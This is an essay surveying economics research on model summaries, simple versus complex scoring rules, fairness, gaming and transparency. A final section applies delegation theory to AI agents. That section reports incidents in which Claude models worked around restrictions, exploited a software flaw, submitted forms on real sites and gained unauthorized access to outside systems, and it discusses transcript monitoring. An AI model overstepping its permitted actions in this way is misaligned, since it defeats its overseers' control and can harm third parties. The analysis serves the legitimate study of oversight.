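Summaries can mislead an overseer because many different functions have the same summary. Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) study how useful a summary is when nobody exploits this ambiguity. Their paper, *Explaining Models*, is an updated version of the 2024 work that Fudenberg and Liang describe. In it, a principal receives an honest simplification of a function she cannot understand and then chooses an action. For example, a transport authority might decide where self-driving cars may operate, based on a simplified account of how the cars respond to road conditions.

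If the authority cares only about the average net benefit, a linear regression is as useful as complete knowledge of the function, because a regression with a constant always has the same average as the function it describes. The authority can treat the regression as if it were the true function, and even a regression on a constant alone would be enough. The lending regulator needs more than the average because her loss depends on how far each score is from her ideal, and errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

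If the authority instead cares about the worst road conditions, no summary of limited length helps, however many terms it has. Yang and colleagues prove that for all but finitely many conditions, any outcome is consistent with any given summary. For example, a car could behave disastrously in one rare combination of weather and traffic without changing the regression.

They also prove that even a tiny difference between the cases used for the regression and the cases that matter can make the summary useless for robust decisions. This is less of a concern for credit scores, because the proof relies on functions that take enormous values in a few cases that the sample overrepresents. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the sample misplaces 1% of the cases, the average score is off by at most 0.01.

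Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the worst-case result. The principal may know enough about the subject to rule out some functions, for example because a treatment's effect cannot fall with age. Or the adviser can recommend an action instead of explaining the function. The principal can follow a recommendation without understanding the function, but the adviser has to know her payoff and want to maximize it. They leave the case of advisers with other aims to future work. In the lending example, a lender asked for a recommendation would recommend its own function.

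## What a small function class costs and saves in prediction

In the credit-card data, limiting the lender to five variables raised its prediction error from 0.0934 to 0.1103. A regulator who expects a limit to raise error that much needs a strong reason to impose one. If simple functions usually predicted as well as complex ones, she could require them and lose almost no accuracy.

### The claim that simple models are just as accurate

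Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more accurate models have to be less interpretable. The claim is mainly about data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests, and less about raw images.

Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A learned list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison does not show that three rules predict as well as the best learned function.

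Rudin also gives more direct evidence on that question. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions. In the end, the most accurate models used only a few meaningful variables.

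The algorithm behind the three-rule list minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. At λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if that removes at least one error per 100 cases. Problems of this kind are hard in general, but the algorithm found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

These comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so they do not cover newer methods for tabular data. They also rely on a broad definition of simplicity, since Rudin counts logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the inputs, as simple. As the credit-card data showed, replacing boosted trees with a weighted sum can worsen predictions only slightly even when dropping variables worsens them a lot.

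Two functions with similar error can still give individuals quite different scores. With squared loss, a function's error exceeds the minimum by its average squared distance from the true probabilities. If the trees gave exactly the true probabilities, the gap of 0.0025 between their error and that of the linear regression on all 518 credit-card variables would mean that the linear scores were typically off by five percentage points.

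### Why a simple function is often among the good ones

Rudin's explanation is that many different functions usually fit a finite set of data with nearly equal accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) develop this into a theory in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Their "Rashomon set" contains every function in a class whose error on the data is within θ of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is that set's share of the class.

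Suppose a bank has 10,000 past loans and wants a rule based on 20 yes-or-no facts. There are at most about 330 billion decision trees of depth three. Assume that one of them has a true error rate within γ of the best complex function's. Then, by a theorem of Semenova and colleagues, there is a 95% probability that the best depth-three tree's error rate on the past loans is at most γ plus 1.2 percentage points above the complex function's true error rate. The bank can therefore search the small class and come close to the best function in the large one.

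The bank cannot check the assumption, because it concerns errors on future loans. Semenova and colleagues treat the simple functions as a random sample of the complex ones and show when the assumption is likely to hold. If there are 100,000 complex functions and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 simple functions is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156.

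They also estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 public data sets, with θ set at five percentage points. Even the ratios they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random sample of 330 billion trees would almost certainly contain no good one, so the sampling theorem cannot explain why simple trees often work. The ratios are probably this small because a tree of depth seven has up to 128 end points, and random answers would be right at all of them about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent of the time. If so, a ratio near 10⁻³⁷ percent means that almost any set of questions works once the answers are sensible, and it is less discouraging for simple trees than it looks.

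Another of their theorems uses approximation instead of random sampling. If every good complex function has a simple one within a distance δ, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then each of these simple functions has an error at most Kδ higher than the complex function it approximates. The simple function near the best complex one is therefore guaranteed to be good, and the size of the Rashomon set affects only how many others there are. The result thus depends mostly on the assumption that simple functions come close to complex ones.

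That assumption becomes more demanding as the number of inputs grows. One way to simplify a smooth function is to divide the input space into a fixed grid and give each cell a constant score. With N cells and d inputs, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving the error takes twice as many cells with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten. A short rule can therefore approximate a complex function well if only a few inputs matter, but may do so poorly if many do.

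On the 38 data sets, when the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees, had error rates within about five percentage points of each other. This suggests running several standard methods first and looking for a simple function if they all do about equally well. But five points is a wide margin for a lender, since it could mean five more wrong decisions per 100 applicants.

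Noise in the outcomes also favours small classes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that, on 19 data sets, the share of good functions fell as the trees got deeper or the linear models larger. It argues that anyone who suspects noise in the data can expect simpler models to perform well, even without measuring the noise. This applies to loan defaults and arrests, which both depend partly on chance.

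Having many good models also has a drawback for the principal. Two functions that are each wrong in 10% of cases can disagree in up to 20%. If the principal demands only a certain accuracy, a biased agent can choose whichever of the good functions suits its own aims. When many functions are nearly as good as the best, a size limit reduces accuracy only slightly, but an accuracy target restricts the agent very little.

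### What a smaller class saves

An agent who picks the function that best fits past cases from a large class may pick one that fits them by luck. In the bank's example, the guarantee is that the best depth-three tree's error rate on past loans understates its true error rate by at most 3.9 percentage points. For depth-seven trees, the same formula gives a limit of 15 points. The typical gap is smaller than these worst-case limits, but they show how the risk grows with the size of the class.

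Economists have studied the same problem for rules that assign people to programmes. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews this literature, which measures a method by its regret: the average welfare lost because the policymaker had to learn the rule from a sample. The central result is by Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018). They study a policymaker who picks the rule with the highest estimated welfare from a class with VC dimension v, using n past cases. The regret is at most

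C × (M/κ) × √(v/n),

where M is the range of possible outcomes, κ is the lowest probability with which any type of person was assigned to either option in the past data, and C is a constant. No method can improve on the rate √(v/n). When n is at least 16v, every method has a worst-case regret of at least about 0.03 × M × √(v/n).

Suppose a government has data on 10,000 people and wants to decide who should get job training, and annual earnings range from zero to 50,000 euros. The lower bound on worst-case regret is then:

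| VC dimension of the class | Worst-case regret per person, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 euros |
| 10 | 47 euros |
| 100 | 148 euros |

To bring the last figure down to 15 euros, the government would need data on a million people.

This bound covers only part of the principal's loss, because it compares the chosen rule with the best rule *in the same class*. A class containing the single rule "train nobody" has no regret by this measure, however much good the training would do. The principal must also count the approximation error, which is the difference between the best rule in the class and the best rule overall. As the class grows, the approximation error falls and the estimation error rises.

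Charles Manski's earlier work, which Opocher also reviews, accounts for both errors and is less favourable to simple rules. Suppose the government can either treat two groups alike or decide separately for each. If the groups are equally large, Manski's condition guarantees that separate decisions have the lower worst-case regret with data on four people, one trained and one untrained from each group. A common rule could give half of all people the wrong treatment, and in the worst case the loss from that mistake is as large as possible. If one group makes up 1% of the population, the condition requires a sample of about 4,400 people.

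Jörg Stoye proved that pooling groups is never best by this standard if training may affect each group in any way. Pooling can be best if the policymaker knows in advance a limit on how much the effect of training differs between groups. The statistical case for a small class thus depends on prior knowledge that the omitted distinctions matter little.

A small class does not help if the data are misleading. The upper bound assumes that past assignments to training depended only on facts the policymaker can see. Jin and colleagues relax this assumption in a study of a US job-training programme, where the usual method would have trained nearly everyone. As they allowed for stronger hidden influences, their method increasingly selected people with more education and lower past earnings. In data on Head Start, a US preschool programme, the usual method would have enrolled no children, while theirs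 gave priority to those from poorer families with less educated mothers.

### Simplicity and fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, every simple rule can be replaced by one that is both more accurate and fairer. A principal who accepts some loss of accuracy because she expects a simple rule to be fairer may therefore give up fairness as well.

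In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits them from the top. Each applicant belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true value depends on a list of facts, and group membership makes no difference once those facts are known. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some facts and ignoring the others, as a short decision tree does, and scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average value. Efficiency is the average value of those admitted, and equity is the share of them from group D.

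Suppose a course has 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and 370 places. Only people with both a prior qualification and a strong work sample are suitable.

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification and strong sample | 360 | 10 |
| Qualification only | 90 | 40 |
| Strong sample only | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 |

A simple rule uses only the qualification and fills the 370 places at random from the 500 people who have it. A better rule also uses the qualification but ranks the 90 members of group A with weak samples behind everyone else who is qualified. For any number of places, the better rule does at least as well as the simple one on both measures.

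| Rule | Suitable people admitted | Admitted from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification only | 274 | 37 |
| Same, but weak samples from group A go last | 334 | 45 |
| Qualification and group membership, most accurate ranking | 296 | 0 |
| Qualification and work sample, most accurate ranking | 370 | 10 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be improved in this way. They look for a cell that contains either members of group D with above-average values or members of group A with below-average values. Moving those D members up or those A members down raises both efficiency and equity. The difficult part is showing that at least one of these moves always works.

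The table's third row illustrates their other main result, that simplification creates an incentive to discriminate. Among qualified applicants, 80% of group A are suitable but only 20% of group D. An institution that sees only the qualification and cares only about accuracy therefore wants to know each applicant's group, and would give every place to group A. If it could also see the work samples, it would have no use for knowing the group.

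A strict limit on inputs can even make group membership the best input to use. Suppose an applicant is suitable if they have at least two of three traits, and each trait is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. If an institution may look at only one fact and admits half the applicants, 91% of those admitted are suitable when it selects on a trait, and 97% when it selects on group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan relate these results to laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after such laws took effect.

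### How far the fairness theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a better complex rule exists, but an agent who is free to use any function may choose a different one. In the last row of the table, the most accurate ranking admits 10 people from group D, while the simple rule admits 37. In the credit-card data, the approval gap was also wider for the unrestricted lender than for the lender limited to five variables, and a targeted summary closed the gap. To get the improvement, the principal has to steer the agent towards the better rule.

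The improved rule may also be hard to use. In the example, it treats two people with identical qualifications and work samples differently because of their group, which the law may forbid. Some improvements in the proof come from separating identical applicants at random. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which no improvement is possible without this, although the rule in that example belongs to a broader class than the simple rules defined above.

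Kleinberg and Mullainathan define group D as disadvantaged only if the ratio of group A to group D rises at every step from less to more valuable combinations of facts. A lower average for group D is not enough. In their counterexample, group A has the higher average value, 0.182 against 0.174. But among people with a certain trait, group D averages 0.825 and group A 0.72, and among those without it, group D is also slightly ahead. A simple rule that uses only this trait and group membership favours group D, and no other rule improves on it in both respects. They leave open how far their condition could be weakened.

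The theorem also excludes cases in which the true function is simple, for example because one of the facts has no effect. It extends to any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to applicants of different value, including points systems with ties, even though their cells are not simple in the original sense. The model excludes a weighted sum that gives every type of applicant a different but slightly wrong score, because it requires each score to be a true average.

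That requirement matters most for a principal with limited data. The model assumes that the institution knows the average value in every cell, however small, so it leaves out estimation error, the main statistical reason to prefer a small class. In the example, only 10 of 1,000 applicants are suitable members of group D, and a real institution would have to estimate the value of such rare combinations from a few past cases.

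It also leaves out the benefit of being able to inspect a rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that an interpretable rule may be easier to check for bias, and that more people may be able to help design it. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS might be using instead. If the rule had been published, anyone could have checked whether it used race.

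### When a size limit helps with an aligned agent

An agent who shares the principal's aims and may use any function can always choose a small one. A size limit can therefore benefit the principal only if the agent would otherwise choose a function too large for the available data, or if complexity has drawbacks that the agent overlooks.

The credit-card data illustrate how few cases a large function needs to be worthwhile. In a linear regression, each coefficient increases the expected error by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of cases. With about 240,000 files for fitting, the 513 extra coefficients add about 0.0002 to the error, while the information in those variables reduces it by 0.0144. The five-variable regression would predict better only if there were fewer than roughly 4,000 files and the modeler already knew which five variables to use.

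Even then, a competent agent can choose the limit without the principal. It can fit functions of several sizes to one part of the data and keep whichever does best on the rest. Opocher reports that Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2021) show that a procedure of this kind has nearly the same guarantee as one that uses the right class from the start. The extra regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of classes tried. A limit set by the principal helps if the agent skips this check, or if she knows something about the problem that is not in the data.

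Some drawbacks of a complex function appear only after the agent has fitted it. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 items has at least one error 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three items. An agent who tests both functions on clean data will not notice this difference. Users may also need to combine a score with facts that it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the whole rule would see what was missing and could allow for it.

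An aligned agent may also settle for a complex function because a good simple one takes more work to find. Fitting boosted trees is easy with standard software, while finding the best short rule list or points system can require specialist algorithms and knowledge of the subject. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This ban would not reduce accuracy, but someone would have to look for the interpretable model. Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so the principal could learn how much accuracy she would lose under a size limit before imposing one.

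## When more transparency lowers the principal's payoff

Rudin's case for readable rules assumes that the principal loses nothing by seeing more of what the agent does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, notes that Holmström proved a similar result in 1979, that more information about the agent never hurts a principal who can tie the agent's pay to whatever she observes. In delegation, however, the principal cannot make such payments. The agent may also act differently when she is watching, and so may the people the agent's rule scores.

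### An agent who wants to look able

Prat distinguishes between observing an agent's action and observing its consequences. Suppose a branch manager has to decide whether to expand. Expanding is right if the local market is strong and wrong if it is weak, and strong and weak markets are equally likely. Half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognizes a strong market, but has only a 50% chance of recognizing a weak one. Other managers have a 50% chance of being right in either market. Managers do not know whether they are able, and they care only about how able head office thinks they are.

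If head office learns only whether the decision turned out right, the manager does best to follow their impression, and the decision is right 62.5% of the time. Head office's belief that the manager is able rises from 50% to 60% after a success and falls to 33% after a failure. (Prat gives 40% for the last figure, but then the two beliefs would not average out to 50%.)

Now suppose head office also sees the decision itself and expects managers to follow their impressions.

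| Decision | Belief that the manager is able, if the market was strong | If the market was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 67% | 50% |
| Hold back | 0% | 50% |

Expanding never looks worse than holding back, and it looks much better if the market turns out to be strong, so a manager who thinks the market is weak will expand anyway. Prat shows that in every equilibrium of this example, the decision does not depend on the manager's impression of the market. The decision is right only half the time, and head office learns nothing about the manager's ability.

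The problem arises because able managers are better at recognizing only one kind of market. Let A be the difference between able and other managers' chances of reading a given kind of market correctly. If "strong" is the more flattering impression, managers still follow their impressions when

A(weak)/A(strong) ≥ [P(strong) × P("strong" | weak)] / [P(weak) × P("strong" | strong)].

In the example, A(weak) is zero, and the condition holds once able managers recognize weak markets at least 75% of the time. Head office should then look at the decision, because it learns more about the manager without changing the manager's behaviour.

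The field evidence is thin. Prat cites a 1992 study in which US pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, even though professional investors monitored the pension funds' strategies more closely. Conformity would explain this, but so would other differences between the two kinds of fund. According to *Costly transparency*, observing consequences can also hurt the principal when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, because it can push the expert towards whichever action is more likely to be right.

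### An agent who submits a function once

Unlike the manager, a lender that submits a scoring function to a regulator satisfies only some of Prat's premises.

The lender in Blattner and colleagues' model has no reputation to protect. It cares about its predictions, and the regulator's opinion of it has no effect once the function meets her requirements. A lender that needs her goodwill for its next application would have a motive to conform, as would a software vendor that hopes to sell to other clients. This motive exists even if the lender submits the function only once, because it designs the function knowing that she will read it. If the data show that some apparently reassuring fact predicts default, a lender worried about looking careless might leave it out.

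Prat's agent also knows something that the principal does not. If the regulator knows the joint distribution of the data, as she does in the later version of Blattner and colleagues' model, she can tell that a surprising coefficient is correct. The danger is greater when only the lender has seen the training data.

The premise that the principal has little other evidence of ability is the one that carries over least well to scoring functions. One decision moved head office's belief from 50% to 60%, but a scoring function makes thousands of predictions, and the regulator can test them on past cases before anyone uses the function. If a lender drops a useful variable to look sensible, the regulator can see the loss of accuracy. Conformity seems most likely to be a problem where outcomes are rare or take many years to appear.

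### Applicants who know the rule

The people being scored can also react by changing the facts the rule uses. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how much weight a decision-maker should then put on those facts.

Suppose a lender wants each applicant's score to equal their natural credit record η, which is the record they would have if nobody were scoring them. The lender sees only the actual record,

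x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight that the lender's rule puts on the record, γ is the applicant's ability to game it, and m measures how easy the record is to manipulate. The score is βx plus a constant. If everybody had the same γ, gaming would raise all records equally and the constant could cancel it out. Gaming destroys information because some people are better at it than others, and the lender cannot tell a good record from a well-managed one.

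If η and γ are independent and η has a variance of 1, the lender's expected squared error is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, with k = m² × var(γ).

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between applicants, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. A lender that regresses η on the records it observes gets a coefficient of 1/(1 + kβ²). If it keeps updating its rule to match, it can settle only where the weight β equals this coefficient, which means β + kβ³ = 1. But the weight that minimizes L satisfies β + 2kβ³ = 1, so the lender should treat the variation due to gaming as twice as large as it looks.

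With k = 0.875, the weights come out close to those in Frankel and Kartik's own illustration:

| Rule | Weight on the record | Coefficient the lender then observes | Squared error | Applicants' spending on gaming (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.875 | 100 |
| Updated until it settles | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.300 | 49 |
| Best with commitment | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.273 | 37 |

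Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that the best weight is below the settled one, including when η and γ are correlated. At the settled weight, the lender is already using the data as well as it can, so lowering the weight slightly reduces accuracy very little. The lower weight also reduces gaming, and the resulting improvement in the data outweighs that small loss.

All of this assumes applicants know the weight. If they never learned it, their records would equal η and the lender could score them perfectly with a weight of 1, so disclosure lowers the lender's payoff even under the best disclosed rule. The result also depends on gaming ability adding noise to the records. If applicants with better records also find it easier to improve them, the lender may lose no information.

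Publishing a rule can even help the principal. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes a case where publication effectively reduces the weight on a fact that is merely correlated with quality. Applicants then compete harder on the facts that cause quality, which better applicants can improve more easily.

### The experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to measure how much a principal loses by disclosing its decision rule. They built an app that imitates Kenya's digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants instead.

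In some weeks, the app paid participants a flat amount, to show how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, it paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, to show how easily they could change it. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

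The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, to participants whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. An ordinary rule, fitted to normal behaviour, paid for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts. A manipulation-proof rule, which allowed for the expected gaming, cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

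The experiment randomized which rule participants faced and whether they could see it. Those who could see it got the formula written in words, along with a calculator that showed what they would earn. Every rule used at most three behaviours. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that the app presented the formulas in whole numbers because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. Participants who had seen the rule for a characteristic never later got a secret rule for that characteristic.

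The table shows the typical error for all the characteristics in the experiment, measured as the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Manipulation-proof | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from disclosure at 9.3% rather than 11% because they compare the disclosed manipulation-proof rule with the secret ordinary rule, which most organizations would otherwise use. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the true loss could be quite small or nearly twice as large. Measured in squared error, the losses of 23% and 9.3% become roughly 51% and 19%.

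The manipulation-proof rule did about as well as the ordinary one when the rules were secret and clearly better when they were disclosed. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant. Phone use was also a weak guide to income, explaining less than 3% of the variation, so a rule based on normal behaviour had a typical error only about 1% smaller than that of a flat payment. The experiment therefore shows how much gaming can damage a rule, but it is weaker evidence of how much a useful credit score would lose.

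Each challenge lasted a week, and with more time participants might have found better ways to game the disclosed rules. The comparison also assumes that secret rules stay secret. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's approval rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

Many companies keep their rules secret and refit them when people start to game them. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how badly this approach can perform, the ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Refitting reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next refit brought it back to about 4,200. The manipulation-proof rule had an error of 7.

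### Who gets to see the rule

If only the regulator sees a rule and she keeps it confidential, applicants cannot game it and competitors cannot copy it. As examples of the concern that disclosure leads to copying, Prat mentions shareholders who prefer secrecy to letting rivals learn an unpatentable idea, and investment funds whose strategies others could imitate.

Copying can also hurt a principal who does not care about the lender's profits. Suppose a lender can develop a better scoring function for 2 million euros. The function will earn it 3 million if nobody copies it and 1 million if rivals do. If the lender has to publish the function, it will not develop it, and the regulator will be left with the old, less accurate one. If the lender has to show the function only to the regulator, it will develop it as long as it thinks the chance of a leak is below 50%. Prat mentions the copying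 argument but sets it aside, and does not estimate how often disclosure deters development. Cofone and Strandburg warn that companies have an interest in exaggerating the risk.

Conformity, by contrast, depends on what the overseer herself sees. A lender that wants to impress the regulator has the same reason to conform whether or not the regulator publishes the function.

European law contains a disclosure duty that falls between disclosure to an overseer and publication. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, cites Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which require organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of the automated systems that process their data. This makes gaming almost as easy as public disclosure would, since anyone can apply for a loan and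 tell others what they learned. But the duty covers the logic of the system, which can be much less than the complete function, so it exposes less to competitors than publication would.

This duty applies in late 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's July amendments to its separate AI Act moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that it does not affect the data protection regulation, apart from two specified articles.

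A principal cannot easily run a trial to learn how much disclosure would lower its payoff, because a rule shown to some applicants may soon reach all of them. Björkegren and colleagues propose estimating the loss from how people respond to payments for single behaviours, without revealing the rule's weights. In the 2025 version of their paper, this method predicted a loss of 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they measured.

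### Promising not to look, or to look later

Each of these losses is smaller if the principal can commit herself in advance, but she will be tempted to break the commitment. Once the manager has made a decision, head office would always like to see it. Prat points out that head office benefits most from looking in exactly the cases where it should have promised not to. A lender that has put a weight of 0.61 on credit records is similarly tempted to raise it to the 0.75 that the new data support. If applicants expect the lender to raise the weight, they will game the records more.

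Competition makes the commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik note that underusing credit data puts a bank at a disadvantage to other banks, so the market ends up at the settled weight. They suggest that the government could intervene. A regulator who capped the weight on easily manipulated facts could make every lender's scores more accurate, even though each lender would prefer to exceed the cap. Restricting the function here helps a principal whose agent wants the same predictions as she does.

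Head office can inspect some decisions rather than all or none. In the example with the branch manager, it can inspect up to two decisions in seven at random without changing the manager's behaviour, provided it always learns how the decision turned out. If it learns the outcome only half the time, the limit falls to two in thirteen. Prat proves that, in general, the more reliably the principal observes consequences, the more often she can observe actions without changing the agent's behaviour.

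Delay works for the same reason. If head office judges the manager before the outcome is known, the manager always wants to report the more flattering impression. If it waits, a manager who fakes an impression risks a visible failure. Waiting is enough to deter faking when able managers recognize weak markets at least 75% of the time, but not in the original example, where they only guess. Prat reports that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, does not let citizens see the papers behind a public decision until the government has implemented it.

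Delaying publication can also protect proprietary work. US regulators proposed letting investment funds wait, usually for 60 days, before publishing their holdings, so that others could not copy their trades in time. Delay protects a scoring rule less well against gaming, because publishing last year's rule is safe only if this year's is sufficiently different, and a rule that predicts well probably changes slowly.

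### Openness for its own sake

The principal's loss in these models measures only the accuracy of decisions, not what applicants spend on gaming. In Frankel and Kartik's model, that spending is proportional to the square of the weight, so reducing the weight from 0.70 to 0.61 lowers it by about a quarter. A principal who cares about applicants as well as accuracy should therefore set the weight below 0.61.

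The models also leave out legitimacy. People may be entitled to know why a lender refused them a loan, and they may be more willing to accept a decision they can check. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that a policymaker could discourage gaming by making the rule harder to understand, but object that this defeats a major purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are judged.

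How much accuracy to give up for transparency is a political judgement, but the Kenyan results at least suggest how much would be lost. Some principals, such as courts and welfare agencies, may have to give reasons even if their decisions become less accurate. For them, the useful comparison is between the two disclosed rules, since a secret rule is not an option. Of those two, the rule that allowed for gaming in advance had a typical error 11% lower.

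## Delegating to a trained system whose aims are unknown

A credit-scoring function has no aims of its own and returns the scores the lender built it to return, so the regulator only has to ask what the lender wants. Other machine-learning systems choose actions themselves. For example, an AI agent built on a large language model can take an instruction such as "collect these data", plan the steps and carry them out. Its developer cannot tell from its code what it will do in a new situation.

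The results about permitted sets apply to a trained system with unknown aims only if their assumptions hold. Most of these results assume that the agent cannot leave the permitted set and takes the permitted action it most prefers, and that the principal knows which actions are possible and how the agent's bias is distributed.

### Restrictions that do not hold

In Holmström's model, the agent stays within the permitted set because it has no other options. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, went beyond what its developers intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to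 US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

A Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that in most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web or filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

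Clearer instructions help if the system misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but only enforcement helps if it understood the limit and got around it anyway.

The added loss from an imperfectly enforced cap depends on the agent's bias. Suppose the branch manager obeys the cap of 900,000 euros unless they want to exceed it by more than 100,000. At a bias of 100,000, head office's loss rises only from 0.0087 to 0.0093, and it would be 0.0100 if the manager ignored the cap. At a bias of 400,000, the best cap is 600,000 and gives a loss of 0.0747, but the loss would be 0.1600 if the manager ignored it. Enforcement therefore matters most for agents whose aims are far from the principal's, and those agents also gain most from evading the cap.

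### Actions the principal did not know about

A principal can also be wrong about which actions are available to the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

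Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set that contained the fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which the company used Claude to review, and it found no other case as severe.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the models' aims than they would be if the models had known the facts. A manager who orders a million euros of equipment on a real order form may have no wish to overspend if head office said the form was for practice.

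When the principal does not know every action available to the agent, how she writes the permitted set matters. "Only these seven budgets" and "anything except these" can describe the same set if both parties know all the alternatives. But if the agent finds an action the principal has not thought of, only the second rule allows it. This is a reason to use a short list of permitted actions even if longer rules take no extra effort to write. In the uniform example, a list of seven budgets already does better than full discretion, so the principal need not give up much for this protection. The protection still depends on enforcement, however, and the models in the September report were supposed to have no internet access.

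### A bias that nobody has measured

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* calls it unrealistic to assume that a principal knows an AI system's bias. Not knowing the bias does little harm if she knows the probabilities. Suppose the manager's bias is equally likely to be 100,000 or 300,000 euros. If the state is uniformly distributed, the best cap in millions of euros is one minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 776,000 euros. The expected loss is 0.0332, only 6% more than if head office knew the bias each time and set the cap to match.

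Leaving out a possibility is much more dangerous. Under the cap of 900,000, a manager who wanted to harm head office would pick whichever end of the range is further from the useful amount, causing a loss of 0.52. If all other managers have a bias of 100,000, this cap is worse than deciding alone once the chance of a hostile manager exceeds about 15%. A narrower range of permitted budgets, from 250,000 to 750,000 euros, is safer. The loss is 0.27 with a hostile manager and 0.015 with an ordinary one, so this range beats deciding alone until the chance of hostility reaches about 27%.

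Some of the earlier results hold even if the principal does not know the agent's bias. If she can check the value of each proposal and accepts anything above a suitable threshold, she gets at least half the first best, however the agent ranks the projects. This guarantee assumes that the agent wants some project to go ahead, since a hostile agent could leave her with nothing by making no proposals. It also depends on her being able to verify the value of proposals, and people often turn to AI systems for answers they cannot easily check.

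### Whether the system chooses what it likes best

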